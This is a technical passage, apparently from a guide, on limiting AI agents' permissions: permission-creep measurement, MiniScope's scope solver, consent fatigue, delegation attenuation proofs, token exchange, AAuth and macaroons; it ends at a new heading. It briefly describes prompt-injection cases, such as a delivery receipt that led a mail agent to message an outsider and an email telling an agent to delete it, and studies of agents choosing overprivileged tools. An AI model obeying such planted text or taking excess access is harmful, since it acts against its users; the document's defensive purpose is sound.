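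*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures unneeded authority by counting, at each step, the permissions that an agent could use but does not need. In a task with the steps read, configure and send, an agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two too many at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If every permission expires at the end of its step, the total is 0.

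Over 12 simulated workflows, these arrangements averaged 26, 13 and 0 units. Handing out permissions later halved the total but did not reduce the 13 units from permissions that were no longer needed, which were present in both arrangements without expiry. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2 7B, handled mail, and an untrusted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with expiring ones. The legitimate work was finished in every run.

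The zeros follow from the design, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the workflows themselves and gave their software the exact needs of each step in advance, which an ordinary issuer would not have. The result still suggests that the invoice agent's permission to read should expire before its permission to pay begins. But any hidden text would still be in the model's context when the payment token arrived, so that token also needs its limit on the amount.

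### Who chooses the scope

Ana's permissions and the agent's are recorded somewhere, but the task's needs usually aren't, so somebody has to work them out. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority. The agent may discover which document or tool it needs only after looking at its first results.

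If Ana had to choose the scope herself, she probably wouldn't know which permissions are needed to pay invoice 1041. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 84 scopes covering 247 operations in the workplace chat service Slack, and few users could pick the right ones.

An administrator could instead write a fixed policy. For example, the policy could let a payment run read one invoice and its purchase order, and pay no more than the amount in the purchase order. Text in the invoice can't raise this limit, because the limit comes from the purchase order. A fixed policy works well for a job that the company does hundreds of times a month, but much less well when Ana asks an agent to "sort out the problem with this supplier". Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes keeping a fixed limit on each role's permissions, adding a classifier that narrows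 them to the task, and prohibiting certain combinations of permissions.

A model could read Ana's request and propose a scope for almost any task, but the evidence on how well models do this is discouraging. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study, in which frontier models left out permissions a task required and also granted sensitive or unused ones. Telling the model to be more cautious wouldn't fix both kinds of error.

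Hidden text could also influence the choice. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that addresses this danger. The software that hosts the agent checks a prediction of what the task will need and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available. A malicious file therefore arrives too late to raise the ceiling, but the prediction has to be made without information that the agent may need to plan properly.

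A fixed policy can make nearly all the scoping decisions for the invoice agent. For less predictable tasks, a model can propose a scope within a fixed limit, and a person can decide whether to exceed that limit.

### How MiniScope derives permissions

MiniScope lets the model choose its plan but not its permissions. The agent first submits the operations it plans to perform. A solver, an ordinary program without a language model, then finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them.

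To do this, Zhu and colleagues collected from each service's documentation the operations that every scope permits. If everything that one scope permits also falls under another, MiniScope places the narrower scope below the broader one in a hierarchy. The solver gives each scope a cost, equal to the number of operations it permits, and solves this problem:

```text
minimise    the total cost of the chosen scopes
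subject to  at least one chosen scope permits each planned operation
```

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for all the operations together. Suppose the agent has to list invoices and download one. Scope P permits listing invoices and listing suppliers, scope Q permits downloading invoices and downloading contracts, and scope R permits listing, downloading and searching invoices. P is the narrowest scope for listing invoices and Q is the narrowest for downloading them, but together they permit four operations, including two on suppliers and contracts that the agent doesn't need. R covers both required operations and permits only three in total. Such overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

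Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since one operation that sends money can do more damage than ten that read. Zhu and colleagues leave the measure open to change. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they don't discuss whether the minimal set of scopes is unique. Two different sets could both be minimal for the same plan, and a user might strongly prefer one.

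If the plan needs permissions that the agent doesn't yet have, MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse them or allow them once, for this session or always. It then gives the agent a session token that works only with MiniScope. A checker intercepts every tool call, compares it with the granted permissions, and attaches the user's real credentials if the call passes. The agent never holds those credentials. If it did, it could submit a harmless plan, collect the credentials and then carry out a different plan.

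In one example from the MiniScope paper, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete messages. The user, who only wanted a reply, has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes and compared their choices with the solver's. Commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found an equally small set, by MiniScope's own measure, in 70–83% of cases, while two openly available models did so in 20–34%. Newer models may do better, but a solver can give the exact answer once it has the plan, so there is little reason to use a model for this step. The solver and checker added 1–6% to the running time, excluding the time users took to answer.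 Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested broader permissions than their advertised actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested permissions covering 50 operations when permissions covering 32 would have been enough.

Language models generated the tasks in these tests, and the design covers only a single agent. A larger gap for the invoice agent is that once the user has granted a scope that permits payments, MiniScope doesn't check whether the agent pays $1,200 or $4,900. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an extension could examine the recipient and other details of each call, but they kept permissions coarse to avoid overwhelming users with questions.

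### Consent fatigue

One worry is consent fatigue, in which people see so many permission requests that they stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. But a person who has just approved fifty reasonable requests is likely to approve the next one too.

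Products differ in when they require the user's approval. In 2025, according to Zhu and colleagues, Claude required it before every call to tools that users had connected themselves, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex required it only before high-risk actions such as network access. Connectors to services such as Gmail required it only once, during setup.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. One simulated user, played by a language model, answered a quarter as many prompts as it did when every operation needed approval. The simulation involved no real people, so it didn't test whether people would read the prompts. When a simulated user always picked "always allow", the prompts stopped after the first few requests, leaving the agent with standing permissions again.

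If the invoice company lets its fixed policy handle routine payments, the agent can ask fewer questions. When the agent does have to ask, structured permissions let it ask about a specific payment. Ana can judge "Pay $1,200 for invoice 1041?" much more easily than "Allow `payments:write`?"

### Long tasks and changing plans

Some tasks take longer than a token should last. Suppose invoice 1041 has to wait two days for a manager's signature. A two-day token would cover the wait, but it would remain usable even if Ana changed jobs in the meantime. It is safer to save the task's state, let the token expire, and request a new one when the signature arrives. The issuer then rechecks Ana's permissions and the agent's.

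An agent that receives a new token should recheck its old plan before resuming it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate an agent's queued action, and that a missing acknowledgement can leave the agent unsure whether the action happened. If the payment service stopped responding just as the old token expired, the agent has to find out whether invoice 1041 has been paid before it tries again.

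By then Ana's own login may have expired too. The Transaction Tokens draft says the token service must refuse a request based on an expired token. But to cover scheduled jobs, the draft also lets an internal program sign its own statement of whom it is working for. A company that uses this option relies on the program's statement as evidence that Ana still wants the payment, so it should restrict which programs may make such statements and for which tasks.

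Plans also change while a token is still valid. The agent may find that a credit note reduces the amount due and need permission to read the note. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more as needed. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a standard error for a token whose structured permissions are insufficient, which would include machine-readable information on how to fix the problem. An agent could then request exactly the missing permission instead of asking for broad access to be safe, as it might today.

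However, the new plan may have come from an attacker. The issuer should apply the same ceiling to requests made mid-task as to those made at the start, and send anything above it to a person. It should also keep permissions from accumulating. When a plan changes, MiniScope's solver keeps every permission already granted and searches for the smallest addition. Within a session, this resembles the arrangement in Yu and colleagues' study that reduced early exposure but left stale permissions in place.

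### Services that accept only a static key

Many older services can't check short-lived tokens and accept only a fixed API key. The company can give the key to an intermediary, a program that stands between the agent and the service. Suppose the bank gateway accepts only a fixed key. The agent sends the intermediary its 15-minute token and a request to pay invoice 1041. The intermediary checks the request against the token as the payment service would, adds the key, and forwards the request to the bank. It then returns the bank's answer to the agent without the key.

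MiniScope's checker does this with users' credentials. Zhou and Zhang's SUDP ties a user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out the matching operation itself, so the agent can't use the approval for anything else.

This arrangement gives the agent narrow, temporary access, but the key is as powerful as before. An attacker who breaks into the intermediary gets that key and probably many others. The company has to protect the intermediary more carefully than any single agent, replace the keys regularly, and block every other route from the agent to the bank. A developer who leaves a copy of the key in the agent's configuration file defeats the scheme. The bank will record every payment under the same key, so the intermediary has to log which agent made each request, on which run and for which user.

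## What it means for a sub-agent not to exceed its parent

The parent invoice agent holds a token for one run, which lets it pay invoice 1041 and spend at most $1,200. If it starts a payer sub-agent, the payer should be able to do no more than the token allows. A program can check this easily when the permissions are a list of files or a maximum payment. The check is harder when the permissions describe a task in words, or when several sub-agents share one budget.

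### The condition and its proof

Take a sub-agent that has no permissions except those it receives. Its grant, G, is the set of requests that its credential lists. Its effective permissions, E, are the requests that should actually succeed, and they are the overlap between its grant and its parent's effective permissions:

```text
E(child) = G(child) ∩ E(parent)
```

Suppose the parent can read invoices for cost centres A and B, and mistakenly gives its sub-agent a grant for A and C. The sub-agent can then read only A's invoices, because the parent had no access to C to pass on.

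Ana, the first grantor, is number 0 in the chain. The agent she asks is 1, that agent's sub-agent is 2, and so on. The sign ⊆ means "is part of, or equal to".

```text
1. E(1) = G(1) ∩ E(0), so E(1) ⊆ E(0).
2. If E(n) ⊆ E(0), then E(n+1) = G(n+1) ∩ E(n) ⊆ E(n) ⊆ E(0).
3. By induction, E(n) ⊆ E(0) for every n ≥ 1.
```

No descendant can exceed Ana's permissions, however long the chain grows and whatever the models in it do, as long as software outside the models enforces the intersection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses the same formula in a delegation scheme where each agent's scope is the overlap between the previous principal's scope and the scope of the new agent's role. These scopes also list prohibited combinations of actions, which accumulate down the chain while the permissions shrink.

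Rampalli (2026), in *PEDIGREE*, one of several individual proposals for a standard, states the condition as a test:

```text
for every action a and resource r:
    if the child may do a to r, the parent may do a to r
```

When a parent grants the reader too much, the intersection trims the grant from A and C to A, while Rampalli's test rejects it. Rejection seems better when the issuer creates the credential, because the parent finds out about the mistake before the reader starts work. The intersection is still useful when the reader later makes a request, because the parent may have lost some permissions by then.

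A sub-agent's grant has to be compared with its parent's effective permissions, as the Coalition for Secure AI specifies. The invoice agent's standing permissions allow payments of up to $5,000, but on this run it may pay only $1,200. An issuer that compared the payer sub-agent's grant with the standing limit would approve one for $4,900.

The proof also needs every step to hold, so *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires the verifier to check every link in the chain. Suppose the payer may spend $1,200 but grants its sub-agent $4,900, and that sub-agent grants $3,000 to a second sub-agent. A verifier that checked only the last link would compare $3,000 with $4,900 and accept the $3,000 grant.

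A grant can satisfy the condition and still be too broad. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) allows a child's authority to be "equal or narrower", so a parent could give its reader sub-agent everything it has, including the power to pay. Somebody still has to choose a grant well below that maximum.

### Scopes that a program can compare

A verifier can apply Rampalli's test only if it can decide whether one scope lies inside another. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) observe that attenuation therefore needs a "semantic ordering" of scopes for each domain. In their example, a document belongs to a folder, the folder to a workspace and the workspace to an organisation. They expect limits on resources to be more practical than limits on actions, because an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance.

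Two folders are easy to compare. To decide whether `invoices/cost-centre-a` lies inside `invoices`, a program starts at the first folder and moves up through its parents until it reaches the second folder or the top. It must follow the folder structure, because comparing only the first few letters would wrongly place `invoices-archive` inside `invoices`.

Some scopes can't be ranked against each other. Neither cost centre A nor cost centre B contains the other, so an agent with access only to A can't grant a sub-agent access to B. The verifier can still decide such a request by refusing it.

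A parent's task might be described as "Resolve the billing dispute with Harlow Paper" and its sub-agent's as "Pay Harlow Paper what we owe". Paying may resolve the dispute, or it may concede the point in dispute. A language model could be used to judge whether the second task falls within the first, but a different model might give a different answer, and an email from Harlow Paper could influence either of them. The company can keep such descriptions in its credentials to help people understand them, but it should put the limits themselves in fields that an ordinary program can compare.

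Rules with conditions fall between these cases. The Coalition's sample policy permits payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers. Suppose the payer's rule permits payments of up to $1,200 and doesn't mention suppliers. The payer's limit is lower, but its rule isn't narrower, because it would allow a $1,000 payment to an unapproved supplier, which the parent's rule forbids.

A program can find such gaps by static analysis, which examines the two rules for all possible requests without running them. Rampalli requires a proof by static analysis for every child whose policy is written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. His proposal also accepts two other policy languages but specifies the proof requirement only for Cedar.

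Niyikiza instead restricts what a rule may contain. His conditions have defined types, so a verifier can compare them by structure, for example one maximum with another. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, also relies on explicit rules to decide when one authority includes another.

Macaroons, an older token design, avoid the need to compare scopes. A holder can add conditions but can't remove any, and a request must satisfy all of them, so authority can't grow. But Niyikiza notes that macaroons express conditions in free form and that the target service evaluates them at run time. Other parties may therefore be unable to tell beforehand what a token allows. Macaroons also wouldn't fix the problem with the Harlow Paper descriptions, since the payment service would still have to decide whether a particular payment helps to resolve the dispute.

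### Six types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which a grantor can combine. The last column of this table shows what the condition requires of a sub-agent's grant for each type.

| Type | Example | The sub-agent's grant must have |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do whatever Ana may do | No more than Ana's own authority |
| Scoped | The agent may read cost centre A's invoices | The same actions and resources, or fewer |
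| Conditional | The agent may read them only from the company's network | Conditions at least as strict |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may start sub-agents, but they may not start others | A lower remaining depth |
| Temporal | The agent may read them until 14:15 | The same expiry time, or an earlier one |
| Group | The agent may act once two of three managers agree | At least the same approvals |

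Their model records users, agents, delegations and resources as a graph, and checks it whenever an agent makes a request. If Ana loses access to a folder, every agent whose access came through her loses it at the next request. With about 786,000 relations in the graph, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so looking up current permissions for each request seems practical. But the data were synthetic, and the slowest checks took much longer.

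Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent gets access to a resource only if three things are true:

- Some person has permission to use the resource.
- A valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

This keeps every agent within a person's authority, but it doesn't keep a child agent within its parent's. Suppose the finance director can open invoices for cost centres A and B, but the parent agent's session covers only A. If the parent delegates to a reader agent whose session covers B, the reader meets all three requirements for opening B's invoices, which the parent can't open. To prevent this, someone has to add a condition to the delegation or restrict what the reader's session can cover. Ibrahim and Li let whoever writes the policy decide how scopes are ordered, and list a formal treatment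 of attenuation as future work.

### Expiry, audience and depth

Comparing only actions and resources leaves out when and where the sub-agent can use its credential. If the parent's token expires at 14:15 and the payer's at 15:00, the payer can keep making payments for 45 minutes after the parent no longer can. Rampalli therefore limits a child's lifetime to the time its parent has left, so a payer that starts at 14:10 gets at most five minutes.

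The child's audience, meaning the services that accept its credential, must also be a subset of the parent's, because permission to write allows different actions at a document store than at a payment service. The limits on time and audience both fit the original formula if each request in the set includes its time and destination.

Remaining depth, the number of further delegations a chain still allows, doesn't fit so neatly. For most limits a child may have as much as its parent. If that were true of depth, an agent with a remaining depth of two could start a sub-agent with a remaining depth of two, which could do the same, and the chain would never end. The number has to fall by at least one each time:

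```text
depth(child) ≤ depth(parent) − 1
```

An agent with a remaining depth of zero can't delegate. The Coalition recommends that a company set a maximum depth for delegation chains it controls. Once an outside agent joins a chain, the company may be unable to reliably count the agents that follow, so the Coalition asks it to at least limit the scope and lifetime of the authority it hands over.

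### Three payers and one budget

Suppose a scheduled run has the parent agent's full daily limit of $20,000 and starts three payers, each with a daily limit of $10,000.

```text
each payer:         $10,000 ≤ $20,000
all three:      3 × $10,000 = $30,000 > $20,000
```

Each payer passes the test on its own, yet together they can spend $10,000 more than their parent could, for example by making six payments of $5,000, each of which the parent could have made. Testing for set inclusion doesn't catch this because the test applies to one request at a time, while the limit applies to the total. Other quantities add up in the same way, and Muruaga's budgets also cover irreversible actions, computing costs and a score for how much damage an agent could do.

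One solution is to split the budget in advance, so that the payers' limits, plus whatever the parent keeps for itself, add up to no more than $20,000. The parent might give the first payer $10,000 and the other two $5,000 each. They can then work without further contact, even on separate systems.

But the parent has to guess how much each payer will need. Suppose the invoices come to $4,000 for the first payer, $9,000 for the second and $2,000 for the third. The total of $15,000 is well within the budget, but the second payer can pay only $5,000 of its $9,000. The first payer has $6,000 to spare, yet the parent can't safely reassign that money while the first payer's credential still allows that payer to spend it.

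The alternative is a shared counter. The payment service keeps a running total for all three payers and refuses any payment that would take it above $20,000. It has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, with $16,000 already spent, two payers could each request $4,000 at the same moment. Either payment alone would fit within the limit, so the service would approve both and bring the total to $24,000.

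Muruaga requires such a single-step update before each action. In his proof, each agent also inherits the amount its parent has already spent, so it can't start again from zero. But the proof follows one chain at a time. If the three payers copied the parent's figure and then kept separate totals, each could still spend its full $10,000.

If a shared counter fails, the payment service has to stop paying or risk overspending. A hijacked payer could also use up the whole budget before the others had paid anything. The company can prevent that by keeping the $10,000 limit on each payer and adding the shared limit of $20,000. This combination is probably best for the invoice agents, since every payment passes through the payment service anyway. Splitting the budget makes more sense when the sub-agents use services that can't share a total.

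Rampalli criticises a rival proposal, AIP, for leaving total budgets to the platform that runs the agents, because an attacker who took over the platform would defeat the only check. Under his own proposal, a request must satisfy both the parent's grant and a ceiling that the operator sets for all agents. But as he writes the rule, each check covers a single action on a single resource. Both checks would allow all six $5,000 payments unless the operator's ceiling also applied to a running total.

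### An agent with rights of its own

According to Rampalli, another proposal, AAuth, explicitly rejects scope attenuation, the requirement that authority must narrow. The requirement also looks wrong in some ordinary office work.

Suppose Ana's assistant agent asks the company's payroll agent what her take-home pay will be in December. To work this out, the payroll agent needs salary records and tax tables that the assistant can't open. If the payroll agent's permissions had to stay within the assistant's, it couldn't answer.

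The payroll agent, however, is an independent agent that others call as a service, not the assistant's sub-agent. The payroll department deployed it and gave it permissions, and it keeps running after the assistant has finished. The Coalition's invoice agent similarly calls separate agents for exchange rates and fraud scores, and a fraud-scoring agent would be of little use if it could read only the invoice it was scoring.

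The Coalition distinguishes an agent's own permissions from its delegated ones, which allows for such an agent, but Ibrahim and Li require agents to act only under a user's delegation. The two positions are compatible if the payroll manager is the first grantor of the payroll agent's permissions. The agent then belongs to a second chain with the manager at the top, and the proof applies within that chain.

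The assistant must not be able to borrow those permissions. The payroll agent is technically able to look up the finance director's salary, but if it did so at the assistant's request, it would be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

So when the assistant asks for a particular person's pay, the payroll agent should need both its own permission and authority that Ana has delegated. It can read its tax tables under its own permission alone. Its answer will still reveal something about records Ana can't open, so the payroll department has to decide which results each caller may receive, and it can't decide this by comparing permissions.

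### A manager who may approve but not pay

Many companies separate approving a payment from making it, so that no one person can do both. Suppose a manager may approve payments of up to $50,000 but may not make them. If she starts an agent to make payments, the formula gives it no permission to pay, because she has no such permission to pass on. That seems odd when the payment needs her approval.

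The formula gives the right result, because if her agent could pay, she could approve a payment and then make it herself through the agent, which is what the company wanted to prevent. The Coalition lists approving and executing as separate actions. The company can allow its own payer to pay up to $50,000 if a manager has approved the payment. The manager's approval meets that condition, but the authority to pay comes from the company. An administrator who sets up this permission acts in the company's name and, like the manager, may have no right to make payments.

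Muruaga represents an approval as a separate token that works once, for one action with fixed details. If the manager approves $30,000 for one supplier, nobody can use her approval for another supplier or a larger amount. All of his other checks must also pass, so an approval can't make up for a missing permission. Ibrahim and Li's group delegation can express a requirement that several managers agree.

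| Situation | Source of the authority | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent starts a reader or payer | The invoice agent | The sub-agent's grant ∩ the invoice agent's effective permissions |
| The payroll agent opens a record that Ana's assistant asks for | Ana and the payroll department | Both must permit it |
| The payroll agent reads its tax tables | The payroll department | The payroll agent's own permissions |
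| A payer makes a payment that a manager has approved | The company | The company's grant, with a valid approval |

An agent with its own standing access can also act as a sub-agent. For example, a company's installed invoice reader might have standing access to cost centres A and B, and a parent agent might give it a task that covers only A. If the reader tries to open an invoice from B, the delegated credential will fail. If it can then retry with its standing credential, the limit on the task has no effect.

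For delegated work, the reader's standing permissions should therefore act only as a second limit, as the role's scope does in Muruaga's formula. In the Coalition's design, an agent working for a user presents the user's delegated token alongside its own credentials, and the services enforce both. The program that hosts the reader must also stop it from sending its standing credential without the delegated token until the delegated task is over.

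## How a sub-agent's narrower credential is derived

At 14:00 Ana asks the invoice agent to settle cost centre A's open invoices. This parent agent receives a token that lets it pay any of those invoices, up to $5,000 each, until 14:15. At 14:03 it starts a payer sub-agent for invoice 1041, a $1,200 payment that should take less than two minutes.

| | Parent | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices it may pay | Any in cost centre A | 1041 |
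| Limit per payment | $5,000 | $1,200 |
| Expiry | 14:15 | 14:05 |

The payer's permissions are a subset of the parent's, as attenuation requires, but the payment service needs a way to check them. The parent can ask an issuer for a new token or derive one from the token it already holds. Alternatively, a central service can record what the payer may do, so that the payer only has to prove its identity.

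### Asking an issuer

Under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, a request to the issuer must include a subject token, which represents the party whose authority is at stake. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token. For the payer, the exchange could go like this:

1. The program that hosts the agents starts the payer and obtains an identity token for it, under the name `invoice-payer`.
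2. The program sends the issuer the request below.
3. The issuer authenticates the program, checks both tokens and applies its own policy.
4. The issuer signs a new token, and the program gives the payer that token and no other.

```text
grant_type:             token exchange
subject_token:          the parent's token for this run
actor_token:            the payer's identity token
audience:               https://payments.example.com
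authorization_details:  pay invoice 1041, at most $1,200
```

This issuer accepts the structured field from Rich Authorization Requests as well as the standard's own `scope` field. The main contents of the parent's token are:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1791382500,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "invoice_payment",
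      "actions": ["pay"],
      "cost_centre": "A",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "5000.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The payer's token keeps Ana as its subject, but it has a new actor, an earlier expiry time and tighter limits:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1791381900,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-payer",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
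  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "invoice_payment",
      "actions": ["pay"],
      "cost_centre": "A",
      "identifier": "1041",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "1200.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The payer's token repeats the cost centre so that the issuer can compare the two tokens field by field. Otherwise, the issuer would have to look up which cost centre invoice 1041 belongs to.

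The payer shouldn't make this request itself. It would need the parent's token as the subject token, and if that were a bearer token, the payer could skip the exchange and use it to make $5,000 payments.

### What the standard leaves to the issuer

The token exchange standard does not require the issuer to make the new token narrower than the old one. The requester may name a scope or omit it, and the issuer decides what to grant. Jones and colleagues leave the tokens' security characteristics outside the standard, and suggest a restricted scope and a short lifetime only as ways to reduce abuse.

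One of the standard's examples shows how much freedom this gives an issuer. A program presents a token that has the scopes `orders`, `profile` and `history` and expires in 590 seconds. The issuer returns a token with the same scopes that lasts an hour, so it outlives the original by about 50 minutes. That may be reasonable between two systems that trust each other, but a company that did the same for its sub-agents would let them keep working long after their parent's authority had ended.

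The issuer therefore needs a rule of its own. AuthHero, an authentication server, returns an error if the request includes a scope that isn't in the subject token. This is easy to check for strings such as `invoices:pay`, but the check wouldn't show that $1,200 is less than $5,000. AuthHero also doesn't support actor tokens. Under the standard, an exchange without an actor token can produce only an impersonation token, so the payer's token would be narrower but wouldn't contain the payer's name.

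The company's issuer should make at least these checks before it signs the payer's token:

- The parent's token is still valid, and the new one doesn't outlast it.
- Every permission and service in the new token falls within the parent's token.
- The actor token belongs to a sub-agent that this parent may start.

The standard's optional `may_act` field can help with the last check. It identifies a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If the parent's token listed `invoice-payer` there, the issuer could refuse a token to anyone else. The field covers only who may act, so the issuer still has to decide how much that party may do.

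If a parent agent lists several services and several scopes in one token request, it is requesting every scope at every service, which can be more than the sub-agent needs. Suppose a sub-agent has to read from the document store and write to the ledger. A single request covering both would also include permission to write to the document store and read from the ledger, so the parent should request a separate token for each service.

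The exchange doesn't use up the parent's token or tie the new token to it. The parent can keep paying invoices while the payer works, and a later change to the parent's token doesn't automatically affect the payer's.

### Session policies in the cloud

Amazon Web Services offers a similar exchange for roles. When a program assumes a role, it can supply a session policy, a list of permissions for that session. The session can then do only what both the role and the session policy allow.

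AWS intersects the session policy with the permissions of the role, not with those of the parent that assumes it. Suppose a parent can open only the folder for cost centre A, but a reader role can open the folders for both A and B, and its trust policy lets the parent assume it. Session policies are optional, so the parent could leave one out and give its sub-agent access to both folders. To prevent this, an administrator has to make sure that every parent that can assume a role already has all of that role's permissions.

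Another exception is that a policy attached to a folder can grant access directly to a particular session, and the session policy doesn't reduce that grant. Session policies are therefore a convenient way to narrow a role, but they don't guarantee that a sub-agent stays within its parent's authority.

### Sub-agents in AAuth

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives the job of requesting tokens to the parent. In AAuth, each person has a person server, which represents them, obtains their consent and issues tokens. Each sub-agent has its own name and key, but it may not contact the person server. For the payer, the procedure would be:

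1. The parent asks Ana's person server for a token that identifies Ana to the payment service and works only with the payer's key. It passes this token to the payer.
2. The payer presents the token to the payment service, which returns a signed statement of the access required. The payer sends this statement back to the parent.
3. The parent signs a request to the person server with its own key, and attaches the statement and the payer's identity token.
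4. The person server checks that the identity token names this parent and that the statement matches the payer's key. It then decides the request as if the parent had asked for the access itself, and asks for Ana's consent if she hasn't already given it.
5. The person server issues an access token that works only with the payer's key and lasts an hour at most. If the payment service has an access server of its own, that server issues the token instead.

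The payment service signs a statement that sets the maximum scope of the access token. Because each service signs its own statement, an attacker can't redirect the request to a different service.

The payer can get any permission that Ana would allow the parent to have. The parent can refuse or narrow requests, which Hardt counts as an advantage, but AAuth doesn't require it to. If the parent passed on a request for payments of up to $5,000, and Ana had consented to such payments, the payer would get the same limit.

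AAuth is an individual proposal for a standard. It had reached its eleventh revision by 25 September 2026, and no IETF working group had adopted it. Hardt lists exploratory implementations in TypeScript, .NET, Python and Java.

### Why AAuth lets authority widen between services

Rampalli objects that AAuth rejects scope attenuation, and he also claims that it has no identity for sub-agents. He cites a March 2026 version, from a series of drafts that Hardt has since replaced. The claim about sub-agents is out of date, because Hardt added them in a June 2026 version, after Rampalli published his proposal.

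Hardt's objection about attenuation is correct for services that call other services. He doesn't require the authority a service uses in such a call to fall within the authority it received. In his example, a flight-booking service must charge a card through a payment processor. Neither the user nor the user's agent could charge the card directly, so limiting the service to a subset of their authority would make the booking impossible.

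The invoice company has the same need. Its payment service must instruct the bank to debit the company's account, which neither Ana nor the parent agent may do. The payment service has its own permissions, like the payroll agent that Ana's assistant consults. Those permissions don't justify giving the payer more permissions than its parent, and AAuth treats the payer's request as one from the parent.

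The person server evaluates each call separately instead of applying a subset rule. It can use the mission, a plain-language description of what the agent is meant to achieve. In the August version of the draft, Hardt argues that no policy language can settle whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He expects the person server to make better decisions than fixed rules could, because it has the mission, the request history and a way to ask the user. A person or an AI system may make the decision.

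Hardt is right that fixed rules can't settle every such question. But an attacker's text could influence an AI system that interprets the mission, as with the Harlow Paper dispute. Missions are also optional, so for some calls the person server can rely only on the user's consent and its own policy.

AAuth does set a formal time limit, so a token for a call to another service can't outlast the token that prompted the call. For payments, the company should also add a formal limit on the amount, since the bank gateway can compare $4,900 with $1,200 without any information about the mission.

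### Narrowing a macaroon

A parent can also narrow its own token without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to do this using HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

The issuer begins with a secret key, K, that it shares with the payment service. It computes a first signature from K and an identifier for the run. For each restriction it adds, it uses the last signature as the key for the next one:

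```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "run-82c1 for ana@example.com")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "cost centre = A")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 5000")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 14:15")
```

The parent's token consists of the identifier, the four restrictions and the final signature, s4. It doesn't contain K or any of the earlier signatures. To make the payer's token, the parent continues the chain:

```text
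s5 = HMAC(s4, "invoice = 1041")
s6 = HMAC(s5, "amount <= 1200")
s7 = HMAC(s6, "time < 14:05")
s8 = HMAC(s7, "caller = invoice-payer")
```

The parent gives the payer the identifier, all eight restrictions and s8. When the payer sends a payment request, the payment service recomputes the whole chain from K. If the result equals s8, nobody has altered the token. The service then checks the request against every restriction, so a payment must be below both $5,000 and $1,200.

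Suppose an attacker takes over the payer and wants to pay $4,900. Adding `amount <= 4900` wouldn't help, because the $1,200 limit would still apply. Deleting the last restriction would require s7, which the payer never had and can't compute from s8. Deleting `amount <= 1200` would change every signature after it, and the attacker would need s5 to compute the new ones.

This protection fails if the payer gets the parent's token, because that token contains s4, which the payer could use to build any token the parent could. The host program has to keep the two agents' tokens separate, as it does with tokens from an issuer.

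The `caller` restriction requires the payer to prove its identity to the payment service when it uses the macaroon. Without this restriction, the macaroon would be a bearer token. But the signatures don't show who added a restriction, so tracing the delegation requires other records.

A restriction can also require confirmation from another service. For example, a macaroon could allow a payment only if the approvals system confirms that a manager has approved it. The payer would fetch that confirmation and send it with the macaroon.

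The payment service must refuse any token that contains a restriction it doesn't recognise. If it skipped `amount <= 1200` because its developers had named the field `total`, the signature would still be valid, and the payer's limit would be $5,000 instead of $1,200.

The design's main weakness is the shared key. The payment service needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can create one with any permissions. If the document store used the same key, an attacker who broke into it could create macaroons for payments. Each service therefore needs its own key, which is manageable inside one company but awkward between companies.

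### Biscuit tokens

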